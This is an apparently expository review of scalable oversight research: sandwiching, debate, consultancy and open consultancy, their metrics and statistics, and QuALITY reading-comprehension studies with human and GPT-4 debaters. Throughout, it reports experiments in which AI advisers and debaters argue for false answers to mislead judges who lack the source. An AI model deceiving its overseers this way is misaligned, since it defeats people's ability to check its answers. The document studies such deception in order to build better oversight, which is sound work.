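Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with the model however they liked but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, whose stories ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a five-minute limit. Each question had four possible answers. The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it to be helpful. Kenton and colleagues liken this scheme to open consultancy, because nobody assigned the model an answer to defend.

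| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Five-minute reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for expert humans | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone or people answering unaided, but worse than the experts. They did this partly by finding things they could check. In the reading task, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it. On exam questions, some asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that it could not repeat its earlier answer. Their average confidence on the exam questions also rose, from 54% to 80%. This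 confidence was sometimes too high. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on the stories.

The exam questions barely meet the conditions for sandwiching, however, because participants who worked alone and combined their votes reached 66.0%, about the same as the model at its best. The improvement may therefore have come from combining what the people and the model each knew, rather than from weak judges getting correct answers out of a stronger system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from earlier work that had been optimistic about simple forms of oversight, and concluded that evaluators' own knowledge had probably contributed to the good results. They expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

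Bowman and colleagues also needed judges who would need the model's help, so they dropped one of the five participants in each task, leaving four. The two they dropped did far better alone than the others and better than the model. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the timed stories. Excluding them suited the design, but it also removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer could. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

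### The right verdict for the right reason

Most of these tests record only whether the judge chose the correct answer, but a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. Suppose a medical argument contains a wrong diagnosis, and the judge rejects it because a normal dose looks too high. The experiment counts this as a success, although the judge missed the mistake and may well accept the same diagnosis with a smaller dose.

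To detect such cases, experimenters need to know where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, in which experts marked most of the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. In one subset of the programming data, every argument gives the correct verdict on whether a program works but misidentifies what is wrong with it, so a judge who checked only the verdict would accept them all.

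These labels also help explain failures. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, they may be making more random mistakes, or debaters on both sides may be winning with bad arguments, which training would then teach models to use. The record of right and wrong verdicts looks the same in both cases, but experimenters who know the real flaw can check whether the debaters are pointing to it.

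Labels of this quality are expensive, and many questions remain unusable even after experts check them. The annotators marked only 222 of the collection's 319 medical solutions as reliable, meaning that the question and its answer choices were unambiguous. They accepted 120 of 192 for Lojban, but 1,266 of 1,296 for programming. Experimenters who borrow an existing set of exam questions therefore cannot assume that it meets the first criterion on the 2019 list, a known answer.

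### Repairing a question

The quantum computing question from the second expert debate fails the first criterion because nobody has proved the answer. One fix is to narrow it to the black-box model, which came up in the debate. In this model, the computer can feed settings into the circuit and read the output but cannot look inside. With N inputs, a quantum computer provably needs roughly 2^(N/2) steps, and Grover's algorithm achieves this. For 100 inputs, that is about 2^50, or a million billion. The new question could be "Does the computer need closer to ten thousand steps or a million billion?"

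The false answer is still plausible to a layperson, because quantum computers have a reputation for great speed. The debaters still know more than the judge. The proof that no method can do better is too long and technical for a short exchange, but the rules must still exclude any page that states the result. The judge can check sums like the one above, and each debater can still use one accurate quotation.

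Tells, such as how long a debater takes to reply, need more care because the obvious precaution ruined the debate about PP and BPP. The debaters could write their turns and release them after a fixed delay, which would hide who needed longer. One layperson would ask questions during the debate, but the experiment would count only the verdicts of people who read the transcript afterwards. Because those readers cannot ask anything, each should first explain the question under debate in their own words, so that any misunderstanding comes to light before it affects the verdict.

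One question is not enough data, but computer science has many proven limits on how fast a problem can be solved, and each could supply another question. Language models could replace experts as debaters if experts are too scarce. To study a bias, the experimenters could ask the judges beforehand whether they think quantum computers are fast at everything, then compare the two groups.

The repair makes the task somewhat less realistic. Experts answer the original question partly by judgement, as they do many of the questions debate is meant to help with, whereas the new one can be settled with a textbook on quantum computing.

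## What is a scheme compared with, and how is its benefit measured?

If judges who read debates are right 80% of the time, the debates may have helped them a great deal or not at all, depending on how often the judges would have been right without them. Experimenters therefore have to decide what to compare debate with.

### What the judge would have done anyway

The simplest comparison is with a direct question, which shows whether the scheme is better than no help. This baseline is easy to beat on tasks with a hidden text, because a judge who has not seen the text can only guess. A debate supplies quotations from it, so an improvement might come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that, more generally, schemes differ in how much information or intelligence they give the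 judge, and that it isn't obvious how to adjust for this.

Experimenters can also ask each judge for a verdict before and after the exchange, as Carro and colleagues did, to separate what the judge learned from what the judge already knew. The first verdict can also confirm that judges start out unsure of the answer, as intended. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

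A before-and-after comparison can understate or overstate a scheme's benefit. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, which would make the scheme look less useful than it is. Luck in the first round can have the opposite effect. Suppose judges who know nothing happen to get only 40% of their first answers right. If they ignored the debate and guessed again, we would expect them to get 50%, and the experiment would show a ten-point gain that the debate did not cause. Comparing them with a second group under a different scheme guards against this, provided that both groups have about the same accuracy at the start.

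The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge with full access. Kenton and colleagues measured it by giving the judge the whole article. They say that strong evidence for debate would be judges doing clearly better with it than with the direct question, or even as well as the judge who has the article, and they found neither. Michael and colleagues estimated their ceiling from the debaters, who had read the stories and thought that about 3% of the official answers were wrong and another 10% could be argued either way. By that estimate, even a perfect judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

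With a floor and a ceiling, we can work out how much of the gap a scheme closes:

(accuracy with the scheme − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling − unaided accuracy).

In Bowman and colleagues' five-minute reading task, this gives (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%. On tasks without a hidden text, the ceiling has to come from human experts.

### The dispute over consultancy

Michael and colleagues tested what the opponent contributes to a debate by removing the opponent and keeping everything else, a scheme called consultancy. They gave the lone adviser 1,500 characters per turn, twice what each debater had, so that a round contained the same amount of argument under both schemes. The adviser's assigned answer was wrong half the time, so both answers were equally likely to be right at the start, as in a debate. They also regarded consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has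 learned to argue well for whatever the rater will accept, though they acknowledged that a real model trained this way may be right more than half the time.

The objection to consultancy is that it handicaps the judge. Every debate includes a case for the right answer, but half of the judges in consultancy hear only a case for the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that "debate beats consultancy" therefore means that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. That finding is useful, but it doesn't help anyone choose between debate and a third scheme. Kenton and colleagues, who also used consultancy, agree that it is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

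Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a tougher comparison, in which the adviser picks its own side and training rewards it for being convincing. If a judge would give 70% to the best argument for the truth and 55% to the best argument for the falsehood, the adviser will argue for the truth, even if it would prefer to mislead, because that earns more reward. In ordinary consultancy, the adviser must defend the falsehood half the time. If the judge accepts any answer it rates above 50%, it will accept both arguments and be right only half the time. However, when the falsehood is easier to argue, open consultancy gives the wrong answer every time.

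Two replies to Roger's post defend the older design, at least in part. One researcher, who had used the 50/50 assignment, liked open consultancy as a baseline but thought it should be compared with an "open" debate, in which the AI's choice of side also matters. Judges might also stop paying attention to an adviser that is usually right. Supervisors might then concentrate on the cases where it errs, which would push the odds back towards 50/50. Another commenter doubted that truth is more convincing when an adviser speaks alone. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational, whereas a debate presents both arguments together and makes the judge choose.

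Most of this dispute is about what the experiment should test. Comparing debate with consultancy is a reasonable way to test what an opponent adds when the adviser is as likely to deceive as to help. It can't show that debate is worth having, because a scheme can beat consultancy and still be worse than no help at all. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems. But today's models are mostly truthful, so without the training Roger calls for, the results largely reflect how often the model is right. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' study, Roger describes open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes.

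### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take the objection further and reject the judge's accuracy as a measure of a scheme's benefit. They imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any scheme that relies on a weak judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, although it involves no oversight.

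Their alternative is to measure what the AI stands to gain by being truthful. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. The AI does better by telling the truth if the score is positive and by lying if it is negative. At zero, it has no reason to prefer the truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is correctly zero.

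The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate exchanges. But in a debate between two copies of the same model that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we count as "the AI", so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The new measure then depends only on how strongly the judge believes the right answer. The judge's accuracy is therefore a fair measure of such a debate, but not of consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this made earlier comparisons between the two mistaken.

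A test of the measure used 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and other models, some with a calculator, as debaters and advisers. The test used a version of the measure based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2, to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero.

| What the judge receives | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate (four formats) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
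| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions allowed | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four formats) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

For debate and for no help, these scores convert directly into the average probability that the judge gave to the right answer, which was 84 to 86% with a debate and 81% with no help. Debate is far ahead of consultancy but only three to five percentage points ahead of no help, which shows how the choice of baseline can make a scheme look better.

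Consultancy also did much worse than a single argument without questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the adviser makes the judge easier to manipulate. But only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, so either the questions or this instruction could have caused the worse result.

The measure has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that a model told to lie does so about as well as one that lies without being told to, and an average can hide the rare question on which lying is highly rewarded. It is also awkward to use with human judges. Someone who has heard the adviser defend one answer cannot judge its defence of the other without being influenced by the first, so each question needs at least two judges.

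### Accuracy depends on how often the AI is right

The simplest measure is still accuracy, the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of verdicts. When the judge decides whether to accept an AI's answer, accuracy combines three quantities. Call the share of the AI's answers that are true *b*, the share of true answers that the judge accepts *T*, and the share of false answers that the judge accepts *F*. Then

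accuracy = b × T + (1 − b) × (1 − F).

Take a judge who accepts 95% of true answers and 60% of false ones.

| Out of 100 answers | 50 are true | 90 are true |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| False answers rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Judge's accuracy | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 50% | 90% |

The judge tells true answers from false ones equally well in both columns. In the first, the judge scores 17.5 points higher than blind trust would, and in the second, half a point lower. The benefit falls to zero when the AI is right about 89% of the time (0.40 / 0.45). Above that, the judge rejects more true answers than false ones. An experiment in which the AI is right half the time can therefore make a judge look valuable even though, on this measure, the same judge would do worse than blind trust with a highly accurate model.

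Recchia and colleagues designed their first study around this problem. Each participant saw four questions, and the AI's own answer was right on exactly three of them. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI, and found that it was slightly lower.

Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight. In the second column the judge lets through 6 false answers instead of 10, but rejects 4.5 true ones. If the false answers are security holes in a program, many people would gladly accept that trade-off. Reporting *T* and *F* separately is therefore better, and studies increasingly do this by splitting accuracy according to whether the AI was right. An overall figure hides the difference between a judge who catches lies and one who agrees with everything. Readers can also use the split figures to work out the accuracy for an AI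 that is right more or less often than the one in the experiment. This assumes that people don't become more trusting as the AI improves, though they may well do so.

### Confidence, and the price of another round

A verdict of "probably A" and a verdict of "certainly A" count the same towards accuracy. To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sorted verdicts into bands of confidence ten points wide. In each band they compared the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts:

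calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a judge gives 60 of 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives the other 40 with 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Zero is a perfect score, but on questions with two equally likely answers, a judge can achieve it by always reporting 50% confidence, which gives us no information about which answer is right.

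A scoring rule avoids this by crediting judges for being both right and suitably sure. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the exchange. Someone who reports 50% at once scores −1. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15 before the charge for extra rounds, and one who gives it only 10% scores −3.32.

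Under this rule, a judge's expected score is highest when they report exactly what they believe. A judge who is 90% sure and says so has an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32), or about −0.47. If the same judge claims to be 99% sure, the expected score falls to −0.68, because the small gain when right doesn't make up for the heavy loss when wrong. In general, if q is the judge's true belief and p the reported one, misreporting lowers the expected score by Σ q log₂(q/p), summed over the possible answers. This quantity is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The penalty for extra rounds is the same whatever the judge reports, so it doesn't affect which report is best.

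The judge's score carries a penalty for each round because debaters with unlimited time could quote the entire story, which would close the knowledge gap between them and the judge. With a penalty of 0.05 per round, a judge who is 90% sure should continue only if another round is likely to raise that to about 92%. The debaters face no such penalty, since it would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

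Judges can score badly on this measure even when they are usually right. In consultancy with human advisers, judges were right 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had answered "50%" at the start and stopped. They averaged four rounds, so the penalty for each round lowered their average score by at most 0.2. Even without it, a few confident mistakes would have cancelled out the benefit of their correct answers.

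### Changes of mind

When judges give a verdict both before and after using a scheme, experimenters can also count reversals. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of judges corrected minus the number corrupted, divided by the total number of judges.

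Very different schemes can produce the same overall change in accuracy. If 50 of 100 judges are right at the start, a scheme that corrects 20 judges and misleads 10 raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and so does one that corrects 10 and misleads nobody. But under the first scheme some judges switch from right to wrong, which a more skilful liar might be able to exploit.

The usual statistical test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the people who switched. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each switch were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about 10% for a split of 20 against 10 and about 0.2% for 10 against 0, so the same gain of ten points can be weak or strong evidence.

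Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half of their judges to start from a true general belief and half from a false one. If most had started from a true belief, a scheme would have had many chances to mislead judges and few to correct them.

### How many judgements are enough?

Small experiments can produce large differences between schemes by luck. Experimenters usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the schemes are equally good. An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%.

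For two separate groups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy, both with human experts. To detect that difference, we need 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01, or 256, independent judgements per arm. A slightly more exact formula gives 259, so each arm needs about 260. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of judgements needed.

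Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment of that size has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. They did find a significant difference, but significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect.

The calculation also assumes independent judgements, and several verdicts from one person are not independent, because a good judge is good every time. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. If each person gives m verdicts, all under the same scheme, the required number grows by a factor of

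1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten verdicts per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 494 judgements from about 50 people. Each additional verdict from the same person adds less information. At this correlation, one person's verdicts can never be worth more than ten independent judgements, so each arm needs at least 26 people, however many verdicts each person gives.

Michael and colleagues' data came from only 19 people, and their judges varied widely. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance rose from 0.04 to 0.0487, only just under the usual limit of 0.05. The result is clearly fragile, although the multiplying factor above would be too harsh here because many of the same people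 judged under both schemes.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 in each of ten groups, assuming a medium-sized effect. They recruited 507. With only 200, each of their five schemes would have had 40 judges, and they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 30 points or more between two schemes.

### Who judges what, and in what order

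In a between-subjects design, each person judges under only one scheme. Carro and colleagues went further and showed each participant only one debate, so that nothing learned from one debate could affect the verdict on another. This meant they needed a new person for every verdict. In a within-subjects design, each person judges under several schemes, so their verdicts under one scheme can be compared with their verdicts under another. Differences in ability between judges then distort the comparison less, but practice and tiredness become a bigger problem, so half the people should use the schemes in the opposite order. Each person also needs new questions for each scheme.

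Michael and colleagues' study was closer to a within-subjects design, but it was not balanced in this way. They began collecting debates in February 2023, then added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. By then their participants were practised at judging human debates but still learning to question a lone adviser. Some of debate's advantage might therefore come from practice, although general experience as a judge would have favoured the schemes introduced later.

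The order of the answers matters too. A judge who picks the first answer 60% of the time without reading it will be right 60% of the time if the correct answer always comes first. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues, in a 2024 study of debate, had always put the correct answer first when they used only one order. Randomising the position or presenting every question both ways avoids this problem. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges often favoured a position, more so in debates than under other schemes. Using both orders made the results slightly less variable than randomising did, but it did not significantly change the judges' average accuracy, so randomising is probably enough.

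In a debate, the last speaker can answer the other side's argument without facing a reply. Carro and colleagues had both sides speak simultaneously in every round, because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker. Michael and colleagues did this only for the opening statements, so that a dishonest debater could not go second and build a story around the honest debater's account. Later turns were sequential, which made the argument easier to follow.

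Researchers can also mislead themselves when they analyse the data. If they test 20 effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. Carro and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.25% (5% divided by 20), the next smallest no more than 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

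Preregistration addresses a related temptation by publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their study and disclosed where they departed from the plan. For instance, some of the planned statistical models failed to work, so they reported simpler ones alongside. They also labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory. Their most encouraging result, that arguments for both answers helped participants when the AI was wrong, came from one of these exploratory analyses, so it needs a new test.

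The plan should also state which participants will be excluded. Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks, and recruited replacements. Such rules remove people who click at random, but the results then describe attentive judges, and a company's hurried raters may do worse. A rule can also bias the comparison if one scheme is more tiring and so has more of its participants excluded.

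Pay also affects attention. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and relied on a leaderboard to make them care about their scores. Recchia and colleagues told only half of their participants about a £6 bonus, and this made no detectable difference. To earn the bonus, a participant had to question the AI in a way the same AI could imitate to raise its accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. The best participant's conversations raised it from 75% to 84.9%, so nobody won the bonus. Because the bonus did not reward correct verdicts, the experiment provides little evidence about whether paying for them would make people better judges.

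## Does debate help when the judge cannot see the source?

Much of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from four studies, published between 2022 and 2024, in which debaters read a long story and argued about it. Judges who had not read the story, or had only minutes to look through it, decided who was right. The results seem to conflict. Arguments did not help the judges in the first two studies, but in the last two, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, at least when the debaters were good.

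### One story and two answers

All four studies took their questions from QuALITY, the collection of long passages described earlier. The judge sees a question and two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting to earlier readers. Most of the passages are old science fiction stories, so the judge can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge. The two later studies used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right after reading it at leisure.

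Each debater argued for one answer and could quote lines from the story. In the later studies these were verified quotations, which software had checked against the story. A debater could not pass off an invented line as genuine, but could still lie about the plot or quote a line out of context. The debates ran for several rounds, and in some versions the judge could ask questions between rounds.

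Michael and colleagues published several transcripts about "The Cool War", a spy story in which a Russian agent called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The question is why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The debater for the false answer quoted Pashkov's remark "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The other debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and a later report that the car and the invoice had turned up. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

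In a consultancy on the same question, a lone adviser argued for the false answer. When the judge asked what evidence the other side might use, the adviser mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested, but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. One of the adviser's quotations began only a few lines after the passage about the invoice. After eleven rounds, the judge suspected that the adviser was hiding something, but still chose the false answer, with 60% confidence. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they show how an opponent can help but not how often.

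### Arguments for judges who could search the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the story in the earliest of the four studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the passages and argue for one answer to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets copied from the passage. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and it was five times higher for a false answer because false answers are harder to defend.

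The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could search the passage but had only 90 seconds with it, which was too little time to read it all. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the passage, the snippets and the arguments. For the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The other questions followed the same pattern. Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5.

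A survey of 91 of these workers suggests why the arguments helped so little. Those who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Almost a quarter mistrusted and ignored the arguments, some after being misled. Lack of time was probably not the main problem, because most people answered before the 90 seconds were up and a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed to help because they were independent, so neither pointed out the other's flaws.

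*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this idea by paying professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. The judges this time were 16 freelancers, the better half of a group of 32. They had five minutes for each judgement, could see the passage, and could abstain.

| What the judge saw besides the passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
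|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The small differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained much more often, and the share of wrong answers fell to 13–14% with or without arguments.

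Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate didn't help because of the questions they used. Some had one plainly true answer, but others asked about things like the mood of a story, where both answers were defensible and one was merely better. A rebuttal can expose a false statement, but it is less useful when both sides have a reasonable case. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, they averaged above 7 out of 10 for both true and false answers, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

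### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, except for the lines that debaters quoted. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument. A debater could write 750 characters per round, including 250 of quotation. Judges had no time limit, but each extra round slightly reduced their score. The software released the debaters' latest statements only when both were ready, so that judges couldn't tell who had needed longer to make something up.

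The team also tried GPT-4 as the debater and as the consultant, with people as judges throughout.

| | Number of sessions | Judge's accuracy | New quotation per round, in characters | Share of quotation that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 2% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 35% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 26% |

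The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), as the previous section explained. It arose mostly because people were good at lying when nobody contradicted them. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The researchers examined every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Debates failed for more varied reasons, often several at once. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped after the first round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. In 13%, the question was flawed because it assumed something false or had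 a wrong official answer.

Michael and colleagues find this pattern encouraging. Better debaters would leave out less evidence, and judges could be required to wait one more round before deciding, whereas a better liar would make consultancy worse. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that these debaters' mistakes may partly explain the judges' high accuracy.

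### Why GPT-4 debated no better than it advised

With GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often reused earlier lines. Judges rated the GPT-4 debaters 1.6 out of 5 for how well they responded to each other, compared with 2.5 for people. In GPT-4's debate about "The Cool War", both sides kept returning to Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States and disagreed about what it meant. After four rounds, the judge still thought the two answers equally likely.

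GPT-4 was also bad at lying, which made consultancy safer than it would otherwise have been. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the false answer, but only 74% when it argued for the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell the consultant was arguing for the false answer when it lied clumsily or let slip a good argument for the other answer. An honest consultant gave no such evidence, so judges remained in doubt. Judges learned to ask the consultant for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the correct answer.

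The researchers think that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it a worse liar, and that better instructions might have improved its debating. These results come from a 2023 model that had not been trained to debate, so they are not evidence that debate fails with more capable systems.

### Debates between more persuasive models

Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit from AI debaters. The study used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of the model, and made it more persuasive without retraining, through best-of-16 sampling. The debater wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, selected the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round,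 and a consultant could write up to 300.

The human judges were 21 paid annotators. The researchers chose them from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, rather than for accuracy. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks. Judging across all the team's experiments took more than a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes per verdict. The researchers also used language models as judges.

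| What the judge received | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. A model judge with the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between no help and full access. The team did not test people with the whole story, but used 89%, from an earlier study, as a lower bound for their accuracy.

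The 28-point gain over unaided people is approximate, because their 60% accuracy comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions. The high accuracy with debates is better supported, because people who read finished debates were also right 86 to 92% of the time in earlier trials with different instructions, argument lengths and versions of GPT-4.

Judges were wrong in 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. As in the study by Michael and colleagues, the most common problem in consultancy was that the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser, which happened in 74% of the errors. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a line from the story that would have shown the right answer. In about a quarter, the honest debater didn't answer the opponent adequately, and in a similar share the judge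 missed something important.

Judges could often tell when their verdicts might be wrong. On finished debates, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

### What happens when debaters become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters mislead judges more. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many arguments each could choose from and whether another model criticised its drafts. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by a language model and received Elo ratings. A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about three debates in four. The ratings depended only on which side the judge chose, so the researchers could calculate them without knowing the correct answers.

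Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher ratings. In debates between two copies of the same model, the judge was therefore more accurate when the model had a higher rating. Consultants, by contrast, improved mainly at defending false answers as they became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that training had already made these models good at arguing for the truth, so selecting the most persuasive argument helped them more when they argued for a false answer.

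People were less accurate when they judged debates by two lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was almost the same with these two, although Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above GPT-3.5. Ratings from model judges are therefore an imperfect guide to what persuades people. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also optimises a debater for winning much less strongly than training would, so the trend might not continue with debaters trained to win.

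### Why did only the later studies find a benefit?

The later studies differed from the first two in several ways at once, so we can't attribute the whole change to one cause. But some evidence bears on each possible explanation separately.

The number of rounds explains little about whether debate helps. Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals and saw no improvement. Khan and colleagues' strongest model judge did no better with more than two rounds, and weaker ones got worse. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that model judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

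Michael and colleagues offer a subtler version of this explanation. If a debate can always continue, debaters have a reason to avoid lies that their opponent could expose. The original writers in Parrish and colleagues' second study had no such reason, because they finished their arguments before anyone was asked to rebut them. However, Khan and colleagues' debates always ended after three rounds, with no reply to the final statements, and judges still did well. The opportunity to ask questions doesn't explain the benefit either, because judges in the same study who questioned the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read finished debates.

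Quotations clearly help, but all four studies used them. The snippets in the first two studies were genuine extracts, and judges could click on them to see the surrounding text. Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations with a model judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different plot, and even with them, a dishonest debater who can argue freely has more room to mislead than one who can only quote.

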